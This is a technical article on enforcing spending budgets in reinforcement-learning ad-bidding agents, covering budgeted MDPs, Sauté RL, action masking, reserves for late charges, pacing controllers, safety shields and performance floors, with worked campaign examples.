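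Bidding agents have used the remaining budget for years. The agent in Cai, Ren and colleagues (2017), *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, sees the number of auctions left, t, the unspent budget, b, and a description of the impression. It may bid any amount from 0 to b. Let V(t, b) be the number of clicks it can expect from t auctions with b to spend, and let θ be the predicted chance that the present impression brings a click. Winning at price δ is worthwhile as long as:

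θ + V(t − 1, b − δ) ≥ V(t − 1, b)

The best bid is the highest price, up to b, that satisfies this condition. If 100 yuan would bring 5.00 clicks in the remaining auctions and 99 yuan would bring 4.96, an impression with a 4% chance of a click is worth 1 yuan. The clicks lost per yuan are the bidding rule's shadow price λ, which now depends on the time and money left. In a live test, the agent got 44.7% more clicks than a widely used bidding method. *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018) uses a learned policy that adjusts λ directly, based on seven quantities, including the remaining budget and how fast it is shrinking.

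McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best plan under a hard limit is NP-hard in general, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. This matters less in bidding. If a budget of 960 yuan is counted in whole yuan, the amount left can take only 961 values, and each purchase is tiny compared with the total. Dong and colleagues showed that even a constant bid level can come very close to the best plan.

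### Budgeted decision processes and Sauté RL

Two lines of research made the budget part of the state for learning agents in general, but only one aims at a hard limit.

Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu introduced budgeted Markov decision processes in 2016. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended them to large problems whose rules the agent has to learn. Its policy takes a budget as input so that operators can change the limit after training, which an ordinary CMDP doesn't allow. At each step, the policy chooses both an action and the budget for the next step.

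The limit still applies to expected cost. Suppose the budget is 30 yuan, and the agent can choose between a cautious plan that costs 10 yuan and a bold one that costs 50. If the bold plan brings more reward, the method mixes them, choosing the bold plan with probability:

p = (30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.5

The average cost is exactly 30 yuan, but half the time the agent spends 50.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) designed *Sauté RL* to enforce a hard limit. Actual costs reduce the remaining budget, so the agent can't choose a larger one. Rewards are unchanged while the remaining budget is zero or more, and become minus infinity after a breach. Any chance of a breach makes a policy's expected reward minus infinity, so an optimal policy with a finite expected reward never breaches the limit. The method changes only the environment, and engineers can combine it with almost any learning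 algorithm.

Sootla and colleagues also tested the agent without the remaining safety budget as an input. When balancing a double pendulum, the agent left much of that budget unused and performed worse. On a simpler pendulum task, performance dropped only slightly, because every episode began in nearly the same position and the remaining budget at each step was easy to predict. A bidding day with uneven traffic is probably more like the double-pendulum task.

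One policy can also serve many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it stayed within limits of 40, 60 and 80 without retraining. This suits advertising platforms, where budgets vary widely and many advertisers change theirs during the day. If an advertiser adds 200 yuan at noon, the system adds 200 to bₜ. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents by writing the remaining budget into their input text.

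### Three ways to enforce the limit

Showing an agent its remaining budget doesn't stop it from overspending. Designers can end the episode when the money is gone, forbid actions the agent can't afford, or change the reward after a breach.

**Ending the episode** is the usual choice in training bidding agents, including those of Mou and colleagues. McMahan and Zhu point out that if the episode ends only after a breach, the agent keeps the reward it has already earned, so it gains by overspending on its last action. With 10 yuan left, a fast step that costs 40 still brings a full conversion, and the agent ends the day 30 yuan over budget. The live bidding system in *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) could also overspend. Its monitoring processes checked total spending frequently and stopped the campaign once it exceeded the daily budget, so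 the overrun depended on how much the system could spend between two checks.

**Forbidding unaffordable actions** prevents the breach. If c_max(a) is the most that action a can cost, the agent may choose only from:

A(bₜ) = {a : c_max(a) ≤ bₜ}

The remaining budget never goes negative, which follows by induction. It starts at B ≥ 0, and if bₜ ≥ 0 at step t, the permitted action costs at most bₜ, so the budget is still at least zero at step t + 1. With 10 yuan left, for example, the agent must pick a bid level that can't cost more than 10. The rule works from the first day of training, however badly the agent bids, because it doesn't depend on anything the agent has learned.

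**Changing the reward** leaves every action available and relies on the agent to learn which ones to avoid. Software can't work with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite one. This weakens the guarantee, because any finite penalty leaves some risks worth taking. Suppose a step would bring half a conversion but has a 1% chance of causing a breach. If the total penalty for a breach is 40 conversions, the expected loss is 0.4 and the risk is worth taking. A penalty of 60 would deter the agent, but not if the chance of a breach were 0.1%.

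In the double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of breaches, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary rewards in that task were between 0 and 1 in size. On the simple pendulum, no test episodes exceeded the limit, but a few did in the more complicated Safety Gym tasks. The researchers tested five training runs on 100 episodes each. Even if all 500 episodes were independent, seeing no breaches would be compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 0.6%. The method also offers no protection during training, when the agent still has to learn the penalty for a breach.

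*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) separates the effect of seeing the budget from the effect of the constraint. A simulated car had to reach goals while keeping its total safety cost below 25. Some versions used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost, and others used it to penalize only the part of the cost above 25.

| Constraint | Remaining budget in the state | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes | Reward |
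|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| Average cost | Yes | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| Excess only | Yes | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 | 30.1 |
| Excess only, trained on many budgets | Yes | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 | 33.3 |

When the limit applied to average spending, agents that could see their remaining budget overspent about as often as agents that couldn't. Penalizing overspending made it rare but reduced the reward by roughly a tenth to a fifth. Some episodes still went over budget, so an advertiser with a prepaid account needs the rule that forbids overspending.

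*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) relaxes the hard limit further. The method adds the running excess to the state, deducts a bounded penalty from the reward as the excess grows, and gives it back as the excess shrinks. Over T steps, the total excess grows no faster than roughly √T. This approach might suit a budget that the platform averages over a long period, since later underspending can offset a day of overspending.

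### When the guarantee holds

The proof for forbidding actions assumes that doing nothing is free, that the maximum cost of each action is known, and that each cost is charged to the account before the next decision.

A bidding agent meets the condition on doing nothing because it pays nothing when it doesn't bid, but a car on a motorway doesn't meet it, because the car burns fuel until it reaches the next station. The agent in the worked campaign would also fail the condition if the platform charged 1 yuan per step for its software. At noon, with 48 steps left, it would have to keep back 48 yuan to finish the day. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) handles cases like this by removing actions that would leave too little budget to complete the task safely.

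A bid level applies to hundreds of auctions, so its maximum cost is far above its usual cost. The bidding server can avoid a needlessly low cap on the level by checking the remaining budget before each auction. If the check uses the expected cost of a step instead of the maximum, the hard limit no longer rules out a breach and only limits the chance of one.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, by Mguni, Yang and colleagues, treats budgets and dangerous states differently. Its system tracks the remaining budget by subtracting each action's cost, and blocks actions that would exceed it. This check is exact because the arithmetic is known. Whether an action leads to a collision or dangerously low blood sugar depends on chance events that haven't happened yet, so the system predicts a few steps ahead and blocks actions that look unsafe, with no guarantee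 that the prediction is right.

They tested this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, with a budget of 40 insulin interventions a day. When they blocked actions that would exceed the budget, the agent used 40.0 interventions and kept blood sugar in the target range 91.0% of the time. When they replaced the block with a penalty in the reward and hid the remaining budget, it used 82.6 interventions and reached 96.7%. Blood sugar never fell too low in either version. Each result comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the penalty clearly didn't act as a limit. The better blood sugar control with the penalty also shows that a hard limit can make treatment less effective.

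The guarantee covers only what the system subtracts from the budget. Some other agents in the study averaged about 44 recorded interventions without breaching the limit of 40, because the simulator measured budget use differently from the results table. Similarly, a hard limit on ad spending doesn't cover taxes or agency fees unless the system subtracts them too.

### Late charges and the reserve they require

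Suppose charges in the worked campaign reach the account two steps late, and the agent bids at the fast level of 40 yuan per step until the account is empty.

| Start of step | Money really left | Balance in the account | Does the agent bid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40 yuan | 120 yuan | Yes |
| 25 | 0 | 80 yuan | Yes |
| 26 | −40 yuan | 40 yuan | Yes |
| 27 | −80 yuan | 0 | No |

The agent spends 1,040 yuan, 80 more than its budget, although every action looked affordable. The overrun equals the two-step delay times the spending per step.

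To prevent it, the system has to hold back money for charges that are still on their way. Let the delay be L steps, let m be the most a step can cost, and let b̂ₜ be the balance in the account. At most L steps are still unpaid, so the money really left is at least b̂ₜ − L·m. One more step is safe if that covers it:

b̂ₜ − L·m ≥ m

The reserve is L·m, which is 80 yuan here. The agent may bid only while its balance is at least 120 yuan, so it stops after step 24, having spent exactly 960 yuan.

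A reserve based on the worst case can cause underdelivery. If the steady agent spends 10 yuan per step while the system allows for 40 per step, it must stop after step 87 with 90 yuan left, enough for four or five more conversions. If the system caps each step at 10 yuan, the reserve falls to 20 and the agent can spend the whole budget. It therefore helps to reserve only what each unpaid step could still cost, and to release the rest once the charge arrives.

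Real delays can be much longer than two steps. Google counts an impression only when the ad appears on the user's screen. Bidders have to allow for a delay of up to an hour for most ad space, and four to six hours for some kinds of app and video ads. Six hours is 24 steps, so reserving a fixed 40 yuan for each would take the entire budget of 960 yuan, and the agent could never bid. Most ads presumably appear much sooner, so reserving the expected amount instead would tie up less money, but the agent could then overspend.

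Pinterest's engineers chose that option for the system they describe in Confluent's *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting*. The system calculates expected charges by multiplying the price of each ad already sent out by the chance that it will lead to a charge. It stops showing a campaign's ads when actual spending plus these expected charges exceeds the daily budget. They say the platform doesn't charge for ads beyond the budget, so the platform, not the advertiser, loses money when there is an error.

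An advertiser who has to pay for the overrun needs a larger reserve. Take the version of the worked campaign that pays 20 yuan per order, with 40 customers who have clicked but not yet decided, each with a one-in-ten chance of ordering. If they decide independently, the possible reserves compare as follows:

| Reserve covers | Amount | Ads stop at | Chance of exceeding 960 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
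| Expected orders (4) | 80 yuan | 880 yuan | 37% |
| 9 orders | 180 yuan | 780 yuan | 0.5% |
| All 40 customers | 800 yuan | 160 yuan | 0 |

Only the last row gives a hard limit, and that limit would stop the ads after eight orders. When charges depend on customers' decisions, it is usually more sensible to allow a small chance of exceeding the limit, unless the platform agrees to cover the excess. Garg and colleagues reduced DoorDash's overruns by changing when leftover money is released, which lowers the average overrun but doesn't guarantee a limit.

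Spending records can also be out of date because many machines spend from the same budget. *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (Sarkar, 2026) simulates 50 devices that sell ads for 36 campaigns. Each device records its own sales immediately but receives the others' only at regular updates. With updates every 14.4 minutes, campaigns overspent by 17.8% of their combined budgets. When devices refused any sale that the visible balance couldn't cover, overspending disappeared if records were current, but was still 11.9% with 14.4-minute updates. These figures come from a severe test in which unrestricted demand was 20 times the budgets.

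For a single campaign, Sarkar's bound on expected overspending reduces to p̄(1 + A·Δ), where p̄ is the largest possible charge, A is the number of auctions per unit of time and Δ is the delay. The bound grows with traffic, and so did the overspending. Halving the traffic cut overspending to about zero, while doubling the traffic raised it to 47%.

One remedy is to divide the money in advance. If four servers get 240 yuan each and none may exceed its share, the total can't exceed 960. But if one server sees only 100 yuan's worth of suitable auctions, its remaining 140 yuan go unspent while the other servers run out of money. Sarkar mentions this trade-off but doesn't measure it.

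### What a hard limit leaves open

A hard limit on total spending allows both the fast day and the slow day. It also allows a day on which the agent spends 2 yuan in each of the first 95 steps and 770 yuan in the last 15 minutes. The reward determines when the agent spends, unless the designer adds limits for each step.

In experiments by Mguni and colleagues, agents stayed within their limits but showed both kinds of bad timing. In the diabetes simulation, one agent used none of its 40 interventions for more than six hours, while blood sugar climbed to 255 mg/dL, above the target maximum of 180. In a task with a running robot, agents used all 200 interventions allowed for 1,000 steps and had to go without for most of the episode.

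A designer might try to exclude the slow day with a hard minimum on spending:

P(C ≥ m) = 1

No bidding agent can guarantee this for any m above zero, because rivals may outbid it in every auction or no suitable user may appear all day.

Higher bids make the agent more likely to reach a minimum spend, but they also raise the price of what it buys. An agent that faces a large penalty for unspent money and still has 770 yuan at 11:45 p.m. will bid almost any amount to spend it. The minimum would then lead to wasted money instead of lost sales, and the hard limit on total spending would allow all of those bids.

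## Turning a total budget into a moving limit on each step

A hard limit on the day's total lets the agent spend everything early in the day. A fixed cap on each step prevents that, but it also keeps the agent from spending more when opportunities are cheap and from using money it saved earlier. A designer can partly avoid this trade-off by recalculating the cap before every step from the remaining budget.

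### The Constraint Projection Safety Shield

Tomashevskiy applies this idea to simulated driving in a system called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield. In the notation used so far, the limit for step t is:

kₜ = g · bₜ / (T − t + 1)

Here bₜ is the remaining budget, T − t + 1 is the number of steps left, and g is a context factor between 0 and 1 that tightens the limit when conditions look risky. If the policy's proposed action costs at most kₜ, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the shield substitutes a fallback action.

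In the driving version, the agent's budget is an amount of risk, and an action uses more of it the closer it brings the car to other cars. The factor g shrinks in dense traffic and when the density suddenly departs from its recent average. The fallback is the available action with the lowest predicted risk. The shield changes the car's actions without changing the learned policy, so no retraining is needed.

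Tomashevskiy proves three results:

- **Single actions:** every action the agent carries out stays within the current limit, provided that an affordable fallback exists in every state.
- **The total:** the total cost stays within the budget, provided that the limits themselves add up to no more than the budget.
- **Lost reward:** the shield changes the expected discounted reward by at most ηΔ/(1 − γ), where η is the highest chance of an intervention at any step and Δ is the most that one replacement can change that step's reward.

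A bidding agent easily meets the condition on fallbacks, because not bidding is free. With η = 5%, Δ = half a conversion and γ = 0.99, the bound on lost reward would be 2.5 conversions. But the bound is less useful for bidding, because its proof assumes that the shielded and unshielded agents earn the same reward in every step where the shield doesn't intervene. An agent that was stopped from buying in the morning has more money in the afternoon, so its later rewards differ too.

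The experiments used four simulated driving tasks (merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack), each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 without the shield to 0.0069 with it. The reduction ranged from 84% at the intersection to 96% on the racetrack.

These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence for the moving limit itself, because the only comparison is with an unshielded agent. A shield with a fixed threshold might have done as well. The results cover collisions, proximity and distance, but don't compare total cost with the budget. The traffic levels also don't form a clear scale of difficulty, since the unshielded car merged more safely in the most changeable traffic (0.025) than in stable traffic (0.100). The task also differs from bidding, because leaving the whole risk budget unused is a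 very good result for a driver, but an advertiser who has spent nothing by the end of the day has sold nothing through its ads.

### What the guarantee needs

For a spending budget, the guarantee on the total follows from the same induction used for the rule against unaffordable actions. Without the context factor, the agent may spend at most bₜ/n at step t, where bₜ is the remaining budget and n is the number of steps left. This limit is no more than bₜ, so the remaining budget never becomes negative. A context factor below 1 lowers the limit, so the argument still holds.

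If a step stays within the limit, the agent has at least bₜ − bₜ/n = bₜ(n − 1)/n left for the remaining n − 1 steps, which is at least bₜ/n per step. The basic limit therefore never falls after such a step. The shield can tighten only through the context factor, or after an action costs more than the limit allowed, for example because the cost estimate was wrong, although Tomashevskiy writes that it tightens as costs accumulate.

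It follows that the condition in the theorem about the total is much stronger than necessary. Every basic limit is at least B/T, so the limits add up to at least B, and to exactly B only if the agent spends its full allowance at every step. An agent that saves money breaks the condition. If it spends nothing all day, the limits in the example campaign add up to:

960 × (1/96 + 1/95 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 4,941 yuan

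The agent still can't spend more than 960, because each yuan it spends lowers the later limits. The induction holds as long as no single limit exceeds the remaining budget.

As with the earlier rule, the bidding server still has to check spending during each step and allow for late charges.

### The moving limit in the example campaign

The table shows the basic limit at three points in the day, depending on what the agent has spent per step until then.

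| Spending per step so far | Limit in the first step | Limit at noon | Limit in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 yuan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 yuan | 10 | 18 | 770 |
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 960 |

For an agent that spends steadily, the moving limit equals the fixed cap of 10 yuan, so it also prevents the agent from spending more when conversions are cheap. In the earlier example with two cheap hours, an agent free to spend 30 yuan per step got 52 conversions, compared with 49 under the fixed cap. If the cheap hours come right after midnight, the agent also gets 49 under the moving limit. If they come between 10 p.m. and midnight, an agent that expects them can spend about 8.2 yuan per step until then. This leaves 240 yuan for the last eight steps, which raises the limit to 30 yuan per step and lets the agent get all 52 conversions.

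Quiet hours show the same bias towards the end of the day. If the agent can spend only 4 yuan per step for the first six hours, the limit rises to 12 and the agent can still spend the whole budget. If those quiet hours come last, the limit stays at 10 all day and 144 yuan go unspent, as under the fixed cap.

The shield's effect on the fast agent depends on the fallback. If the shield lowers the bid until the step costs 10 yuan, the agent gets the steady day's 48 conversions. If the shield stops it from bidding, the agent proposes spending 40 yuan at every step and gets no conversions until 6 p.m., when 24 steps remain and the limit reaches 40 yuan. It then spends the entire budget in the evening, at the same rate as it would have without the shield, and ends with 24 conversions at 40 yuan each.

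The slow agent passes every check, and an agent idle for 95 steps may spend all 960 yuan in the last 15 minutes. A second cap can prevent such a burst. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes advertisers who allow no more than half the daily budget in any one hour. The proposed algorithm uses the smaller of an even share of the remaining budget and what is left of the hourly allowance. With an hourly cap of 240 yuan, the idle agent could spend at most 240 in the last step. The other 720 would stay in the account, which is probably better than spending it regardless of price.

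### Weighting the limit by expected traffic

An equal share per step makes sense only if all steps offer similar opportunities. If a forecast gives each step a weight wₜ, such as the number of suitable auctions expected in it, the limit becomes:

kₜ = bₜ · wₜ / (wₜ + wₜ₊₁ + … + w_T)

Suppose the last six hours are quiet and each of their steps gets a weight of 1, while every earlier step gets 3. The weights add up to 240, so the agent may spend up to 12 yuan in a busy step and 4 in a quiet one. It spends the full budget, whereas the unweighted limit left 144 yuan unspent.

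The fraction in the formula is never more than 1, so the induction works for any forecast. A wrong forecast can't cause spending beyond the budget, but it can shift spending to the wrong hours. Suppose the forecast predicts three times the normal traffic from 6 p.m. The agent can then spend at most 6.67 yuan per step during the day and 20 in the evening. If the evening turns out to be ordinary, with 10 yuan of worthwhile auctions per step, 240 yuan remain at midnight and the campaign gets 36 conversions instead of 48. Chen also describes the opposite error, in which a system underestimates the remaining traffic and spends too aggressively early on. Updating the forecast during the day reduces both errors.

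Even a perfect traffic forecast doesn't give the best plan if prices or customers change during the day. Let Cᵢ(s) be the expected conversions from spending s yuan in period i, with each extra yuan bringing less than the one before. The best plan spends until the last yuan brings the same in every period:

Cᵢ′(sᵢ) = λ

A period gets no budget if its first yuan would bring less than λ, the shadow price from the bidding rule. If λ were known in advance, an agent could bid v/λ all day and wouldn't need a plan.

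*Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) shows why it is risky to reuse an old λ. Suppose an agent has a weekly budget of 500 yuan and can choose from 1,000 items that cost 1 yuan each. Last week, the first 501 items were worth between 1.01 and 1.02 points and the rest between 0.99 and 1.00, so the λ that would have spent the budget was at least 1.01 points per yuan. This week, every item is worth between 0.99 and 1.00. An agent that reuses last week's λ buys nothing, although it could have collected at least 495 points.

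Their alternative takes only a spending plan from last week. It replays the old auctions at the old price, records how much the agent would have spent in each, and then adjusts the price this week whenever actual spending departs from that record. The expected shortfall against the best plan is at most:

C₁√(T log T) + C₂ · (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_T)

Here T is the number of auctions, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and Wₜ measures how far the distribution of values and prices in auction t has shifted since last week. Small shifts therefore cause small losses. One past week of data is enough, while earlier work with a comparable guarantee needed many past examples of every auction. *Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (2025) addresses the problem for first-price auctions and measures the error in the finished plan instead of in the data used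 to make it.

### Pacing: following a plan from both sides

Advertising platforms have worked on spreading budgets over time for much longer than safety researchers have worked on shields. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) describes a pacing system as one that sets a spending plan, tracks actual spending, and keeps correcting the difference. Unlike a shield, which only stops the agent from spending too much, a pacing system also raises bids when spending falls behind on a slow day.

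Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2024), in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, use a version of the earlier update for λ that multiplies the price of spending instead of adding to it. With a planned amount mₜ for each step, it reads:

λ ← λ · exp(η(cₜ − mₜ))

The price must start above zero, because multiplication can't move it from there. After several steps, the exponents add up:

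λ = λ₁ · exp(η · (total spent − total planned))

The price therefore rises as the agent gets further ahead of its plan, which makes it harder to spend more. With η = 0.02 per yuan, an agent that is 100 yuan ahead faces a price e² ≈ 7.4 times as high as at the start, so its bids are about an eighth of their initial level. Balseiro and colleagues use a constant plan of B/T per auction and prove that, if payments never exceed bids, the money runs out no more than a constant times √T auctions before the end. None of the limits on total spending provides a guarantee against running out early.

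The formula is dangerous when the agent has spent less than planned. Suppose no suitable user appears between midnight and 6 a.m., but the plan still assigns 10 yuan to each step. The agent falls 240 yuan behind, and its bids rise to about 120 times their original level just before customers wake up. Weighting the plan by expected traffic avoids most of this increase, and an upper limit on bids helps when the traffic forecast is wrong.

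Chen recommends measuring the error as a fraction of the plan, because a platform has to use the same settings for campaigns of very different sizes:

next bid = bid · exp(K · (1 − spent/planned))

This formula reacts more strongly to overspending. With K = 0.1, if the agent spends nothing, the term in brackets is 1 and the bid rises by about 10%. If it spends four times the plan, the term is −3 and the bid falls by 26%. Suppose that doubling the bid quadruples spending, and the fast agent starts at twice the right bid. It spends 40, 22, 17 and 15 yuan in the first four steps, and 11.5 yuan in the eighth. It gets about 70 yuan ahead of plan, compared with 720 on the fast day.

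The correction works only if spending data arrive promptly. Chen warns that when advertisers pay per click, late clicks can look like underspending and cause a controller to keep raising the bid. Traffic can also surge within seconds, too fast for a controller that updates every few minutes. Chen's remedy is throttling, or randomly skipping auctions, which DoorDash also does. Throttling could start, for example, when a campaign has used 80% of its hourly allowance.

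Throttling is a good emergency brake because it limits spending directly. But it doesn't correct a bad bid, so the fast agent would still pay 40 yuan per conversion.

### Controlling the budget and the return together

Many campaigns have a target return as well as a budget, and separate teams often run the controls for each. Balseiro and colleagues compare three ways to combine the controls. The formulas below measure value in money and require at least one yuan of value for every yuan spent. λ_B is the multiplier on the budget constraint, and λ_C is the multiplier on the return constraint.

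| Design | Bid | Campaigns that met the return target | Campaigns that missed it by at most 20% or met it | Value won, relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | v(1 + λ_C)/(λ_B + λ_C) | 62% | 80% | 0.88 |
| Minimum | the smaller of v(1 + λ_C)/λ_C and v/λ_B | 49% | 80% | 0.94 |
| Sequential | v · (1 + λ_C)/λ_C · 1/λ_B | 11% | 26% | 1.44 |

The joint design uses the earlier bidding rule for two limits. In the minimum design, each control calculates its own bid and the system submits the lower one. In the sequential design, the return control passes its bid to the budget control, which rescales it.

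The sequential design fails when the budget is generous. The agent then spends less than planned, so λ_B keeps falling and the factor 1/λ_B keeps growing. The return control should lower the bid, but its factor, (1 + λ_C)/λ_C, can never go below 1. If an impression is worth 0.20 yuan and λ_B has fallen to 0.5, the agent bids more than 0.40 yuan however badly the campaign is missing its return target. With the minimum design, the budget control doesn't affect the bid in this case, so the agent can bid close to 0.20 yuan.

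The figures come from simulations of 105 campaigns, based on data from a large advertising platform, with the day divided into 144 periods. The sequential design obtained 44% more value than the benchmark only because it ignored the return target. More than a fifth of its campaigns spent over twice the value they obtained.

For the joint and minimum designs, both the lost value and the violation of the return target grow roughly with √T. The bound on lost value assumes that auctions follow the same distribution all day, but real traffic doesn't. Liu and colleagues prove a similar √T bound on lost value for multiplicative updates in first-price auctions with a budget but no return target.

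### How far spending may stray from the plan

An agent that follows a plan too closely can miss bargains, because the plan can't anticipate all of them. In *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much freedom an agent can have before the budget makes it impossible to guarantee good results. They ask how far the agent can fall behind the best of F candidate strategies when an adversary picks the rewards.

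The agent has to choose between spending and saving without knowing when the best opportunities will come. Suppose one strategy spends the whole budget in the morning and another spends it in the afternoon. An agent that has spent its money by noon may miss the best opportunities in the afternoon, while one that has saved it may have already passed them up. In the worst case, no method can avoid a loss proportional to the length of the day.

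The dilemma disappears if the strategies alternate quickly. For example, an agent might face a row of strictly alternating red and blue balls with different rewards. It may take half of them, and can take fractions of a ball. It competes with a strategy that takes every red ball and one that takes every blue ball. The two strategies' spending never differs by more than one ball, so the agent can correct any choice almost immediately. Braverman and colleagues give a method that falls behind the better strategy by no more than a small constant, however long the row is.

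The quantity that matters is the largest gap in cumulative spending at any moment:

D = max over t of |(c₁ + … + cₜ) − (m₁ + … + mₜ)|

If all the candidates stay within D of the plan and the agent sees the current rewards and costs before choosing, its shortfall grows in proportion to D·√(log F). If it has to choose before seeing them, the shortfall grows in proportion to (D + √T)·√(log F). No method can improve on either by more than a constant factor. The results assume that the agent can split its choice between actions and that it learns afterwards what every option would have brought. A bidder who loses an auction often doesn't learn that much.

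Earlier work judged strategies more strictly. According to Braverman and colleagues, *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025) compares the agent with strategies that keep to the plan in each round, and allows deviations only with a penalty that grows with their sum. In the example campaign, an agent that spends 20 yuan in every second step exceeds the planned 10 yuan per step in 48 steps, by 480 yuan in total. But few advertisers would object, because its cumulative spending is never more than 10 yuan from the plan.

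The cumulative gap also separates good days from bad ones in the campaign. Spending 30 yuan per step during two cheap hours after midnight puts the agent 160 yuan ahead of a steady plan. The fast day reaches 720 yuan ahead at 6 a.m., and the slow day ends 768 behind. Braverman and colleagues use D to choose fair comparisons, but a designer could also turn it into a safety requirement. The upper side makes a per-step check:

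cₜ ≤ (planned spending up to and including step t) + D − (spent before step t)

The remaining budget is still a second limit. With D = 160, the agent can use the cheap hours fully and reach 52 conversions. But a fast agent can also waste more before the check responds. It bids at the fast level for about 80 minutes, and if the shield then lowers the agent's bids to 10 yuan per step, the agent runs out of money at 8 p.m. with about 43 conversions, five fewer than on the steady day but far more than 24.

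The lower side can't be a hard requirement, but it can trigger an alarm. The slow agent falls 8 yuan further behind in each step, so it would pass the limit of 160 yuan shortly after 5 a.m., with most of the day left to correct the underspending.

### Checking the predicted cost of the rest of the episode

A fixed plan treats every expensive step alike. Predicting later spending could distinguish an agent that buys a bargain and then slows down from one that will keep overspending. Safety researchers have split totals this way for years. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns a limit on total cost into conditions on single steps. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, describes a related method that estimates both the cost so far and the cost still to come. When the cost is money, the account already shows the amount spent, so only the future cost needs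 to be estimated.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply a check of this kind to agents that adapt to a new task from the history of their own attempts, without further training. Four learned estimators predict the total cost from an action to the end of the episode, and the shield uses the highest prediction. It then calculates a margin:

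margin = remaining budget − predicted cost of this action and everything after it

If the margin is negative, the shield multiplies the action's weight by exp(margin), which makes the agent less likely to choose it. A stricter version removes such actions. If this would remove every action, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

In the campaign, an agent that spends 30 yuan in a cheap step but is likely to spend little later passes, because its predicted total is within 960 yuan. An agent likely to bid at the fast level all day fails immediately, because its predicted total is 3,840 yuan. The slow agent passes, as it does under every upper limit.

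The softer version needs care with units. If an action would exceed the budget by a predicted 30 yuan, its weight is multiplied by exp(−30), so the agent practically never chooses it. If the engineers record money in thousands of yuan, the same overrun gives a factor of exp(−0.03) ≈ 0.97, and the shield barely reduces the action's weight.

Kwon and colleagues extend a one-step result into a bound for the whole episode. If at least one action has a non-negative margin at the start, then:

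total cost − budget ≤ sum over all steps of (selection gap + estimator error + prediction error)

The selection gap is the amount by which the chosen action's predicted cost exceeds the lowest predicted cost among the candidates. The estimator error is the amount by which a predicted total falls short of the next step's cost plus the prediction after it. The prediction error comes from the model of the next state.

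This bound guarantees almost nothing for bidding. The cheapest candidate is usually not to bid, so even with perfect predictions the gap in each step is roughly what the agent spends in that step. The gaps add up to roughly the day's total spending, so the bound guarantees only that the agent can't overspend by more than it spends. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis does not certify that the running system is safe. An advertiser would still need the exact check that forbids unaffordable bids.

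In tests on five simulated tasks, the shield usually improved on the same agent without it. In a navigation task, average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.90 while average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. For a simulated four-legged robot, reward rose by 31% and cost fell by 74%. In two other navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs in the first few episodes and lower ones later. For a two-legged running robot, cost fell by 81% but reward fell by 39%, perhaps because the model predicted that robot's movements least accurately. Average costs stayed within most of the budgets tested, and exceeded them mainly when the budget was close to zero. The tests measured average cost per episode, so they don't show how often a single episode went over its budget.

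## Staying close to a trusted policy while learning

An agent can satisfy every upper limit on spending by buying almost nothing. Mou and colleagues therefore limit the loss that an agent may cause while it learns. They compare its results with those of a trusted policy, which is already in use and whose results count as safe.

### The performance floor

Let V be the total value that a policy wins on an average day. The performance floor is:

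V(trusted) − V(exploring) ≤ ε

The exploring policy tries unfamiliar bids to collect training data, and ε is the largest acceptable loss. Mou and colleagues accept a loss of 5%. If the trusted policy is the steady one from the worked campaign, which produces 48 conversions, ε is 2.4 conversions and the exploring policy must produce at least 45.6. A policy that produces the fast day's 24 conversions or the slow day's 16 fails.

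Unlike a fixed minimum, the floor falls when the market worsens, as long as both policies bid under the same conditions, and an agent can always meet it by copying the trusted policy. But the floor applies only to the value won. A policy that got 46 conversions for 1,500 yuan would meet it, so the campaign still needs a separate spending limit.

### Why the agent learns from live auctions

Learning in a simulator would cost advertisers nothing, but Alibaba's simulator could not identify the best of ten policies. Mou and colleagues consider a simulator score below 0.7 a sign of a poor policy, but don't treat a score above 0.8 as proof that a policy is good. All ten scored above 0.8, and three did worse in the live market than the comparison policy.

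Platforms that train only in simulators therefore still experiment on advertisers, because every new policy must at some point bid in the real market for the first time. Live exploration with a performance floor makes that risk explicit and limits it in advance.

### How far a bid may move

The method keeps each trial bid close to the one the trusted policy would choose. This limits the loss only if a small change in one bid can't cause a large change in the day's result. Mou and colleagues therefore derive a bound on how fast the Q function changes with the bid level.

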